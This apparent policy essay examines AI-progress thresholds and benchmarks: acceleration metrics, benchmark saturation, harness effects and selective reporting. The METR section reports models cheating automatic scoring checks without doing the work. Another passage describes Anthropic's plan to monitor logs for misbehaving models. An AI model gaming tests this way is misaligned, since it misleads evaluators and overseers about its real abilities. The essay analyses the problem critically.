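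Outside testers have less reason to ignore problems, provided they don't depend on the developer for their income. Anthropic's policy requires outside reviewers to have no financial interest in the company, but it requires an outside review only in limited cases, such as when a Risk Report covers a highly capable model and redactions have removed important information, or when the Long-Term Benefit Trust requests a review.

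Common thresholds would also make it harder to gain an advantage through weak tests. OpenAI's leaders proposed such thresholds in a post that InfoCom reported on 1 December 2026. Companies would have to prove that they had adequate safeguards each time a model was about to pass an agreed level of capability, so that more cautious companies would not fall behind. The levels would limit how far AI could exceed human abilities, and could change as safety methods improved. OpenAI's leaders did not specify who would enforce them.

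OpenAI suggested basing the levels partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model that gives each correct next token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and a better model has a lower figure. The measure is continuous and doesn't saturate as quickly as exam questions. But the result depends on the text and on how the developer divides it into tokens. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that figures from different laboratories are hard to compare and that perplexity doesn't reflect gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI published its own models' figures to contribute to a common measure, but they come from its internal code and outsiders cannot verify them.

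## Thresholds on the speed of AI progress

Company thresholds for cyberattacks and weapons describe what a model can do. For automated AI research, in which AI systems help to build better ones, the leading companies also set thresholds on how fast models are improving. They worry about a feedback loop in which each model shortens the time needed to build the next, so that dangerous abilities arrive faster than anyone can prepare for them. Anterola and colleagues estimated the harm from AI-assisted cyberattacks, but decided that they could not estimate the harm from such a loop because it has no precedent, so they looked for a change in speed instead.

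### Three wordings

Anthropic's policy of July 2026 sets the threshold at "double the rate of progress in AI aggregate capabilities", provided that automated research plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the increase. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 sets its Critical level at a generational improvement, such as the step from its o1 model to o3, "in 1/5th the wall-clock time of equivalent progress in 2024", with that pace sustained for several months. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has the vaguest wording. A model crosses its threshold if the model's use in AI development has led to "AI progress substantially accelerating from historical rates". Google kept that phrase when it revised the framework in April 2026.

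| Company | Speed-up | Compared with | Duration | Separate test of ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2 times | The rate expected without much help from AI, and the fastest extended rate seen without it | One year, in its explanation of "double" | Models could replace all its researchers and research engineers at no more than five times the cost |
| OpenAI | 5 times | 2024 | "Several months" | An AI agent is a superhuman research scientist |
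| Google | "Substantially" | "Historical rates" | Not given | Models could do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost |

The last column matters because a speed threshold can miss a danger that arrives slowly. Models improving at a steady pace could eventually replace every researcher without progress accelerating. At Anthropic and OpenAI, a model reaches the threshold if it meets either the speed test or the automation test. Google treats full automation as a separate level and recommends stronger security for it. Google expects a speed-up alone to depend on how a company builds models into its working methods, so a thief who stole only the weights would gain less than from a model capable of full automation.

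OpenAI's wording has the most precise number but is hard to apply. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, an online critique, objects that OpenAI doesn't define a generational improvement or "several months", and that the threshold comes too late. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example of the shortened time, which implies about 20 weeks for the same step in 2024. A company that kept up the four-week pace for three months would finish three generations before anyone could confirm that it had crossed the threshold.

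The critique suggests halting development when models can succeed half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two months. This measure comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. Such a threshold on the level of ability would be simpler to state, but Anterola and colleagues note that METR's tests had become less reliable by May 2026 because few tasks were still too hard for the best models.

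### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

Anyone who wants to measure acceleration needs a scale that works for both old and new models. A single benchmark rarely lasts long enough, since it saturates. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks by using item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates how able the students are and how hard the questions are at the same time. In the version that Ho and colleagues developed, a model's expected score on a benchmark is

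score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* describes how steeply scores rise as capability passes that difficulty. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. A computer searches for the values of *C*, *D* and *a* that best reproduce all the known scores.

If an easy benchmark has a difficulty of 2 and a hard one has a difficulty of 4, both with a = 2, a model with a capability of 3 scores 88% on the easy benchmark and 12% on the hard one. Researchers can use these scores to estimate how far apart the benchmarks are in difficulty, and then compare an old model tested only on the easy one with a new model tested only on the hard one. The index can last as long as researchers keep adding harder benchmarks and test enough models on both the old and the new ones.

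Epoch AI rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, according to *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that evaluate AI models. One point is a twentieth of the gap between those two models, which came out about 14 months apart. Differences between scores are meaningful, and the ratio between two rates of improvement would be the same with other anchors. The zero is arbitrary, however, so GPT-5's 15% higher score does not mean it is 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

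*Frontier Lag* also roughly estimates what a gap means to users. It matches a 12-point gap on the ECI to a gap of about 95 points on Chatbot Arena, where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Under the usual formula for such ratings, the stronger model would win about 63% of the votes. The conversion is loose because the audit matched the two scales by how gaps ranked among the papers it studied.

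Ho and colleagues found that capability on their scale has risen roughly linearly over time, even though their method uses no information about dates, so a constant number of points per year is a reasonable baseline. Capability on this scale rises with the logarithm of compute, so gaining a fixed number of points corresponds to multiplying effective compute by a fixed factor.

Anthropic explains its own threshold in the same way. In its example, effective compute normally grows ninefold a year, so doubling the rate of progress would mean 81-fold growth (nine times nine) in a year. At five times the normal rate, the factor OpenAI uses, effective compute would grow about 16-fold in three months instead of 1.7-fold.

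### Five times the usual rate for three months

Anterola and colleagues used the ECI to turn the three wordings into one formula. They measure how fast a company's best model is improving:

r = (C_n − C_(n−k)) / (t_n − t_(n−k))

C_n and t_n are the score and release date of the company's latest record-setting model, and C_(n−k) and t_(n−k) are those of one of its earlier record-setting models. The company crosses the threshold if r is at least five times its baseline rate, r_0, over a period of at least three months. If it releases models more often than every three months, k has to be large enough that the two models' release dates are at least three months apart.

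They arrived at these numbers by comparing how much extra progress the companies' thresholds allow. Under Anthropic's wording, a company that moves at twice the usual speed for a year makes two years of progress, 12 months more than normal. Under OpenAI's, a company that moves at five times the usual speed for three months makes 15 months of progress, also 12 months extra. The match depends on reading "several months" as three. If it meant six, OpenAI's threshold would allow 24 extra months. The comparison also assumes that progress in 2024 was no faster than the longer-term average.

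They tested the formula on Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released in April 2026.

| Model | Date | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 145 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 152 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026 | 161 |

The comparison is between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.5, because Opus 4.6 was too recent to satisfy the three-month rule. The gain was 16 points in 134 days, or 43.6 points a year. The baseline is the period between Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, when Anthropic's best score rose from 122 to 138 in 357 days, or 16.4 points a year. The ratio of the two rates is 43.6 / 16.4, or 2.66.

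Anthropic's models were improving at well over twice the baseline rate, about half the proposed threshold of five times that rate. Mythos Preview would have had to score about 175 to reach the threshold.

The two companies' thresholds are not interchangeable, even though they represent equal amounts of extra progress. A company that improved at 2.5 times the usual rate for a year would gain 18 extra months of progress, more than either threshold allows, without ever reaching a factor of five. Anterola and colleagues present their rule as a minimum that all three companies should be able to accept, and any company could adopt a stricter one. But their rule would miss the steady doubling that Anthropic's policy is meant to catch.

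A rule that limits accumulated extra progress would cover both patterns. Extra progress is (r / r_0 − 1) multiplied by the time elapsed, and the limit could be 12 months. Mythos Preview's extra progress would be 1.66 × 4.4, or about seven months. At the same speed, Anthropic would have reached the limit about three months later.

### What caused the speed-up

A ratio of 2.66 would not by itself meet Anthropic's own threshold, which also depends on what caused the speed-up. Suppose a company's training compute grows 27-fold in a year instead of threefold, while efficiency grows threefold as usual. Effective compute then grows 81-fold, double the normal rate of progress in Anthropic's example, without any contribution from AI. The speed-up came from buying more chips, and progress will slow when the company can no longer afford to increase its purchases at that rate. But if AI did the research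 that caused the speed-up, better models could make the next round of research faster still.

Anthropic excludes doublings that come from more staff, more compute or general productivity. It also requires that the trend seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration if it continues. The standard of proof is low, since it only has to be plausible that automation is substantially responsible. OpenAI and Google also word their thresholds to require that AI caused the speed-up, but they don't explain how to rule out other causes.

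Anterola and colleagues suggest checking whether models are also improving unusually fast at AI research tasks, and whether the compute used for training or experiments has jumped. They argue that faster progress might justify extra safeguards whatever its cause, because new cyber or biological risks would arrive sooner, leaving less time to prepare. That is a good reason to count every speed-up when deciding how often to test models. The cause matters more when judging whether the acceleration will continue.

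Figures on how much AI a company uses do not measure how much faster its research progresses. In September, Fortune (2026) reported OpenAI's claim that its research organisation used 3.1 workdays of AI agents' effort for every workday of human labour. OpenAI also said it had achieved its goal of building an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. Counting humans and agents together, OpenAI would have about four times as much labour, and if that produced four times as much progress, it would be close to its own threshold. But research also needs chips, experiments and good judgement about what to try, and an agent's workday may produce less than a person's.

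In February 2026, Anthropic described the threshold in its policy as compressing two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. Some readers pointed out that this could mean doubling researchers' productivity, so in April Anthropic specified that it meant the overall progress of AI capabilities. The two can differ because researchers who work twice as fast may still have to wait for the same chips.

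### Why the baseline has to stay fixed

An acceleration in AI progress can go undetected if the baseline moves with it. This could happen if a company's models improved by 15 points in one year and the yearly gain then doubled every year.

| Year | Points gained | Compared with the previous year | Compared with the first year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | | 1 |
| 2 | 30 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 60 | 2 | 4 |
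| 4 | 120 | 2 | 8 |

If a company's rate of progress doubles every year, it never crosses a threshold of five when the baseline is the previous year, but it crosses in the fourth year when the baseline is the first year. A threshold of two relative to the previous year has the same weakness. A rate that grew 1.9-fold every year would never cross it, yet after three years would be nearly seven times the original rate. Safety standards that allow each release to be slightly riskier than the last have a similar problem.

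Anterola and colleagues therefore want to fix the baseline period, and they suggest either 2018–2024 or 2024 alone. The longer period gives a more precise trend, while the shorter one gives a higher baseline if progress had already sped up by then. A fixed baseline also avoids the ratchet effect, because a fast year doesn't change how hard the threshold is to cross the next year.

Anthropic has moved away from fixed dates. Its current policy compares progress with the rate Anthropic estimates it would see without significant contributions from AI. By July 2026, Anthropic had added a second comparison, with the fastest rate it had observed over at least three model generations without such contributions. To reach the threshold, progress has to be double both rates. The second comparison guards against an estimate that is too low, but it also raises the threshold. If Anthropic had ever sustained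 more than 21.8 points a year without significant contributions from AI, the 43.6 points a year in the Mythos Preview calculation would not have been double its fastest rate.

Both of Anthropic's comparisons exclude progress that AI helped to produce, so an AI-driven acceleration shouldn't raise the baseline. This works only if Anthropic can tell when AI's contribution became significant. If engineers came to rely on AI gradually, some of the early acceleration could be counted in the baseline.

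### How much the answer can move

The result for Mythos Preview depends on which earlier model it is compared with. It gained 9 points on Opus 4.6 in 61 days, a ratio of 3.29. Opus 4.6 had gained 7 points on Opus 4.5 in 73 days, a ratio of about 2.1. The three-month minimum smooths out such differences, though four months is still a short time for judging a trend.

The scores are also imprecise. Anterola and colleagues extracted them from the PDF of Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, the safety report that accompanies the model. If each of the four scores in the calculation were off by one point, the ratio could be anywhere from about 2.1 to 3.4. The conclusion that the ratio was between two and five would still hold, but only narrowly at the lower end.

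The choice of benchmarks could have a larger effect. Anthropic used its own selection, so its scores are not comparable with Epoch AI's public index. Ho and colleagues found that the overall slope changes little with the selection, but future benchmarks may not behave the same way, and a company that chooses them can favour tests on which its new model improves slowly. Better software around a model, or more computation for each answer, can also raise scores. If newer models benefit more from these, a company that tests them with basic software and little computation will understate its own acceleration.

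A company can also lower the ratio by delaying a release. If Anthropic had released Mythos Preview six weeks later with the same score, its rate of improvement would have been 33.2 points a year and the ratio would have fallen from 2.66 to 2.03. A delay of four and a half months would have halved the original ratio. The model would have been just as useful to Anthropic's own researchers in the meantime. Anterola and colleagues would prefer to use the date when a model becomes available inside the company, but companies do not always publish that date, so outside auditors might have to check it.

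A delay for safety reasons can also lower the speed that the formula measures. Anthropic's six-week postponement of pre-training will do so if it makes the company's next release late. In this case the lower ratio would partly reflect real caution, because a model that has not been trained cannot speed up research.

Even with perfect data, the formula detects acceleration only after it has happened. A company that crossed the threshold in the minimum three months would already have made 15 months of normal progress. Its newest model could not have contributed to that gain, so the next gain may come faster still. Anterola and colleagues accept this because they want a minimum that is hard to dispute, but a government that needed time to respond would want an earlier warning.

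### A threshold met by forecast

Anthropic's policy allows an earlier warning, because either an expected or an observed doubling can meet the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes two versions of the prospectus for Anthropic's planned public share sale. The earlier version said the company "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress.

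A day earlier, Anthropic had published a system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model. The company did not consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research.

Anthropic's policy does not automatically stop development when the threshold is met. The company plans to keep logs of all critical AI development work and use AI to search them for security problems, suspicious insiders and misbehaving models. It also plans ambitious security research, regular tests of how its models behave, and Risk Reports reviewed by at least one independent outside expert. The threshold is meant to match the company's definition of "highly capable" models, so the commitments that depend on its competitors apply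 as well.

Critics wanted more than this. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) reports that the Future of Life Institute and its chair, Max Tegmark, condemned Anthropic for racing towards AI that can build itself. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called at the end of November for legislation that would include limits on recursive self-improvement.

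Anthropic's forecast gives people more time to act than the formula would, but outsiders can't check it yet. Anthropic could make it checkable by publishing the scores and dates it expects. For example, at twice the baseline rate in the Mythos Preview calculation, a company whose best model scores 161 would have one that scores about 194 a year later. An auditor using the same benchmarks could then see whether the rate had doubled, and ask separately how much of the increase was due to AI.

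## Benchmarks built from what the best models fail

An index such as Epoch AI's can measure acceleration only while researchers keep adding tests that the newest models fail. Some designers create these tests by trying questions on the best models available and keeping the ones those models get wrong. The benchmark's difficulty therefore reflects what the best models could do when it was built, much as the 10^25 FLOP threshold reflected the size of the largest models when it was set.

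### How Humanity's Last Exam chose its questions

Humanity's Last Exam (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is a set of 2,500 questions in over a hundred subjects. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released it in early 2025, when leading models were scoring above 90% on older academic exams.

Nearly 1,000 specialists competed for $500,000 in prizes by writing questions with short, checkable answers. Several leading models tried each question, which advanced to review only if the models could not solve it or, for multiple choice, if they did worse on average than random guessing. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that met this standard. Reviewers with graduate degrees improved and graded these in two rounds. The organisers published 2,500 questions and kept others private to check whether developers had tuned their models to the public set.

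The first scores ran from 2.7% for GPT-4o to 13.4% for o3-mini, and Phan and colleagues say the low scores are "partially by design". About a quarter of the questions are multiple choice with at least five options, so guessing on those alone could earn up to 4.8% of the marks. GPT-4o scored less than that because the organisers had removed questions that models had answered correctly, including by guessing.

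Chance also affects which questions stay in the benchmark. Suppose contributors test 1,000 questions on one model, which cannot answer 600 of them and gets each of the other 400 right 80% of the time. It answers 320 correctly, and the organisers keep the other 680, made up of the 600 it cannot answer and 80 that it usually gets right but missed this time.

| | Score on all 1,000 questions | Score on the 680 kept |
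|---|---|---|
| The model during selection | 32% | 0% |
| The same model, run again | 32% | 9.4% |
| A better model that also solves 60 of the hard ones | 38% | 18.2% |

The original model scores 9.4% on a second try without any improvement, because it correctly answers 64 of the 80 questions it first missed by chance. The better model scores 6 points higher than the original on the full pool, but almost twice as high on the exam. If the selection run is used as the baseline, the exam score appears to rise from zero to 18%. Phan and colleagues knew that chance failures remained in their set and chose not to filter them out. They warn that small changes near zero are weak evidence of progress.

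The method also lowers the scores of the models used to select the questions. Suppose two models can each answer 400 of 1,000 questions, with 300 of them in common. An exam made from the first model's failures has 600 questions, on which the first model scores zero and the second scores 17%, although they are equally good on the full set.

Wrong answer keys are a further problem, because a model that answers correctly is marked wrong. Suppose each of the 70,000 attempts had been a separate question and 2% of the keys had been wrong. The models would have seemed to fail nearly all of those 1,400 questions, which would then have made up more than a tenth of the 13,000 sent to reviewers. Phan and colleagues cite an estimate that about 30% of the exam's chemistry and biology answers are likely to be wrong. If that is even roughly right, a chemist who answered every chemistry question correctly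 would still score well below 100% on them.

### Difficulty set by people

The ARC-AGI tests start from what people can do. The latest version, ARC-AGI-3, puts a model into a simple turn-based game without instructions, and the model has to work out the rules and the goal. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that people with no training solved all 135 games. The score for each level is

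score = (h / a)^2, up to a maximum of 1

Here h, the human baseline, is the number of actions taken by the second-best of ten first-time human players, and a is the number the model takes. A model that takes 100 actions where the baseline is 10 scores 1%, so trying every option earns almost nothing. The score therefore differs from the share of games solved. If all levels counted equally, a model could score 63% either by finishing every level with 26% more actions than the baseline or by matching the baseline on 63% of levels and failing the rest.

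This gives the top of the scale a meaning that Humanity's Last Exam lacks, since no one person has the expertise to sit an exam in a hundred subjects. Although people determine how hard each game is, the weaknesses of current models still influence which games ARC Prize, the foundation behind the tests, chooses to build. ARC Prize made ARC-AGI-3 interactive to test abilities that the two earlier versions did not cover, and it says its benchmarks have to advance as frontier AI does.

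Epoch AI's FrontierMath consists of original problems, written by mathematicians, that would take an expert hours or days to solve. Tier 4 contains the hardest of them. A high score is at least evidence that a model can do something experts find difficult. But experts may misjudge what is difficult for a model, which can know an obscure theorem that would take a person a week to find.

### How long the targets lasted

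Neither kind of human anchor made these tests last.

| Test | Early best score | Later best score | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | About 5%, July 2025 | 97.6% on a corrected set, September 2026 | 14 months |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3%, May 2025 | 92.5%, July 2026 | 14 months |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard set-up | 0.37%, March 2026 | 62.7%, September 2026 | 6 months |
| ARC-AGI-3, with the provider's own context management | No comparable score | 99.9%, September 2026 | |

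*Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends that leading models initially score between 0.1% and 10% on a new benchmark. It also cites Ofir Press, who created the programming test SWE-bench and suggests questions so hard that models could become three times better and still score zero. Initial scores on all three tests in the table were within the recommended range. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 started lowest and rose fastest, so a low first score does not reliably predict how long a test will last.

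The rise was also uneven. Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* gives scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released three months later. Claude Opus 5 then reached 30.2%. A regulator who waited for a clear trend would have had only a few months between a score near zero and one above 50%.

Both September results come from the same model on the same day. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes two harnesses, the software in which a tester runs a model. The Standard harness carries forward the notes a model selects. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. With the Standard harness, Astra's score rose from 38.6% at medium reasoning effort to 62.7% at maximum. With the Provider Adapter, Astra scored at least 98.4% at every level from medium up, and at maximum effort it cost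 less to run than with the Standard harness.

OpenAI had complained about this in July. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the official harness, which discarded its reasoning after every action, and 38.3% when OpenAI let it keep its reasoning and turned on condensing. François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, replied that testers may not use a harness built for the benchmark, but may use general settings available to every customer if they report the settings and the cost.

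That distinction is sensible, because people remember their earlier moves when they play a game, and customers can use the same settings. A harness written for particular games is different. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game for which researchers had built a harness by hand and 0% on an unfamiliar one. Still, a comparison over time has to use the same set-up throughout, and for ARC-AGI-3 the rise from 0.37% to 62.7% comes closer to meeting that requirement than the rise to 99.9%.

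### Task length and its ceiling

METR tried to avoid the problem of fixed exams by measuring how long a task a model can do. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced its 50% time horizon, the time that people typically need for tasks a model completes half the time. METR times experienced people on a set of software and reasoning tasks, runs models on the same tasks, and fits a curve to the results. In simplified form the curve is

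p = 1 / (1 + (t / H)^β)

Here p is the chance that the model succeeds, t is the time the task takes a person, H is the time horizon and β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals H, p is 50%.

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that 50% is a low bar from which people can learn nothing about reliability. Under the formula with β at 1, a model with a 16-hour horizon would succeed 80% of the time on four-hour tasks and 95% of the time only on tasks of about 50 minutes.

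Fitting the curve requires tasks that the model fails, and METR ran short of them. In January 2026, METR increased the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). The next month, METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called even the enlarged set "nearly saturated". *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks, so few tasks were left that could show the limit of its ability.

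Claude Mythos Preview then reached "at least 16 hours", with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only 5 of METR's 228 tasks take people that long. With so few, one success or failure can change the estimate a lot, and METR treats values above 16 hours as unreliable.

Marcus replies that the same tasks still leave plenty of room for improvement at 80% or 95% success. That is true, and those figures would be more useful for many purposes. But high success rates are very sensitive to errors in the test. If 5% of the tasks had a broken scoring program, even a model that never made a mistake would barely reach 95%.

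Cheating makes the ceiling problem worse. A model can sometimes pass the automatic check without doing the work, for instance by finding out how the scoring program operates. METR's result for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the runs in which the model cheated. That scoring decision changes the result by a factor of about 24, equivalent to a year and a half of progress at one doubling every four months.

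In November METR published new results. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, say in the title that these capabilities also "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. People had to judge some of this work, which is slower and less repeatable than an automatic check, but the new tasks cover skills that the older ones left out.

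### Hours as a unit

The hour figures in time horizons are less reliable than they look, but they are tempting to use in policy because they are easy to understand. One critic of OpenAI's framework, for example, wanted development to halt when models could complete two-month tasks with a 50% success rate.

Fithian (2026, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Among tasks that take humans about 2 to 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for the models. Raising the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

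ErnestScribbler (2026), in the LessWrong post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested how uncertainty in the human completion times affects METR's results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the testers were systematically faster or slower than METR assumed. A reported horizon of 16 hours could then mean anything from 7 to 37 hours, and the shortage of long tasks adds further uncertainty. In a related criticism, Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR relied on a small and unrepresentative group of testers. This is a bigger problem for a threshold set in hours than for the trend, because a constant error in the human times shifts all the models' horizons together.

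Hours on a test may not correspond to hours at work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares time horizons at 80% success, estimated from the Epoch Capabilities Index, with companies' figures for their own research tasks. The estimates are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Part of the gap may come from converting an index into hours, and companies probably define success differently from METR, but definitions alone can't easily explain a gap this large. Real tasks are less tidy than benchmark tasks, and fewer of them can be checked automatically.

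### Exposure, faulty tests and chosen results

SWE-bench Verified tests models on real problems from open-source software projects and checks their solutions with automatic tests. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected correct solutions. The 138 problems were 27.6% of the benchmark, so at least 16% of all its problems are faulty. A flawless programmer who had never seen the tests might therefore score only about 84%.

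A model can score higher than that if it has seen the solutions. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's finding that performance increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark's software projects during training. Bad tests lower scores and exposure raises them, so a score of 80% could come from a model that is excellent at programming but failed by bad tests, or from a weaker model that has memorized solutions. As models improve, faulty items also make up more of the problems they fail, because even the best models still get most of the broken ones wrong. Faulty items remain in a benchmark built from models' failures for the same reason.

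A model can be exposed to a benchmark's style of problem without seeing the exact questions. Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, and could have trained it on similar puzzles. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that ARC Prize credited the model's score to stronger reasoning. But Opus 5's lead over Claude Opus 4.8 was much smaller on Witness, a private set of puzzle games, than on ARC-AGI-3, and it did worse than the older model in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. These results are consistent with training on similar puzzles, but they do not show what data Anthropic used. The model may well have become both better at reasoning and more familiar with this kind of game.

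Companies also choose which results to publicise and have strong reasons to want impressive ones. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* says OpenAI and Anthropic have fought to outdo each other's time horizons. EconoTimes (2026) reports that OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra highlighted the higher of its two ARC-AGI-3 scores. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, its charts featured tests such as Agents' Last Exam and Terminal-Bench-Science. Zvi, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, calls the charts "somewhat selected", as such charts always are.

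Selection can raise a score even when every reported number is accurate. If luck moves a result by about 2 points from one version of a model to the next, the best of ten equally good versions will score about 3 points above their average. A company that tests ten versions and publishes only the best will therefore look better than an equally good rival that tested only one. The remedy is to agree on the version and settings before the test and to publish every result.

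A legal threshold would reverse the incentive to report high scores, as companies' own safety thresholds can. If a high score brought an expensive duty, a company would have a reason to report results from a simpler harness, a lower reasoning effort or the lowest-scoring run.

### Replacing worn-out tests

Much of this history is ordinary maintenance rather than failure. Replacing a question that every leading model answers correctly is a reasonable use of researchers' time. Akhtar and colleagues point out that saturation can also be good news. If a test measures a skill well and models score near the maximum, the models have probably learned that skill.

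They studied 60 benchmarks and rated 29 as highly or very highly saturated. Their index compares the gap between the best and fifth-best scores with the uncertainty in that gap:

S = e^(−(gap / uncertainty)^2)

S is close to 1 when the top models are practically tied. Akhtar and colleagues calculate the uncertainty using the square root of the number of questions, so that a few enormous benchmarks don't dominate. For a benchmark with 2,500 questions on which the best model scores 92% and the fifth 88%, the uncertainty is about 6 points and S is 0.64, which they class as moderate saturation. If they had used all 2,500 questions, the uncertainty would have been under 1 point and S practically zero.

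The count of 29 therefore depends on a convention. When Akhtar and colleagues used the full number of questions, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, but their order changed little, so the comparisons between benchmarks are more trustworthy than the count. Among benchmarks of similar age, larger tests and tests written by experts were less saturated. Keeping the questions private made no measurable difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, too few to conclude much.

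Akhtar and colleagues recommend that designers decide in advance when to revise or retire a test. This would help researchers more than lawmakers, who may need a number to mean the same thing for years.

Constantly replacing benchmarks also affects how people perceive progress. If designers always publish tests that current models fail, the newest test will always make AI look weak, and a year later the steep rise in scores on that test will make AI progress look like it is accelerating. Both impressions would appear even if models improved at a steady rate.

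### What a rule could use

A fixed score is the simplest option. It can remain useful after a test saturates, because a threshold does not have to separate the leading models from each other. If 60% on some test marked the point at which a model could do serious harm, that would still be true after every company had passed it.

Finding a score with that property is harder. Phan and colleagues say that a high score on Humanity's Last Exam would not by itself suggest that a model could do research autonomously, so a duty that began at a score of 50% would have no particular connection to any danger. A test of a harmful task, like the simulated network attack in Anterola and colleagues' proposed floor, is a better candidate.

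The rule would also have to specify the exact test version, harness, reasoning effort and budget. If the threshold were 50% on ARC-AGI-3, Astra at medium effort would be below it in the Standard harness, at 38.6%, and above it in the other harness, at 98.4%. For a safety rule, the tester should use the best general settings available to customers, since a person who wants to misuse the model will use them too.

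Saturation is most harmful to thresholds based on rank, because ranking requires a test that separates the leading models. On a test with 2,500 questions, two models that each score about 90% have to differ by roughly 1.7 points before the difference is unlikely to be chance. Zvi reports that on one widely used composite index in November, leading models were tied at 62 when he set aside the most expensive setting of one of them. In that case, whether a duty for the top three models applied to a given model would depend on rounding. Choosing questions because one company's model failed them would make this worse, since that model would start at a disadvantage unrelated to its ability.

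A human baseline doesn't move when models improve, and the public can understand it. But regulators would have to specify which humans to compare models with. ARC-AGI-3 uses the second-best of ten beginners, a demanding standard for a beginner but a very low one for an expert. Regulators would also need a task on which matching people matters. Beating beginners at puzzle games has no obvious consequence for public safety, but matching an experienced virologist in a laboratory would have one. Expert baselines are expensive because they require many hours from people with rare skills, and METR's difficulties suggest that even software engineers are hard to recruit in sufficient numbers.

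A composite index can outlast the individual tests in it, and a single faulty benchmark has less influence on it. It works better for measuring how fast models improve than for marking a dangerous level, because its points do not correspond to any particular task. A test that lasts only six months is awkward even for measuring speed, because researchers have to link it to older tests almost as soon as it comes out.
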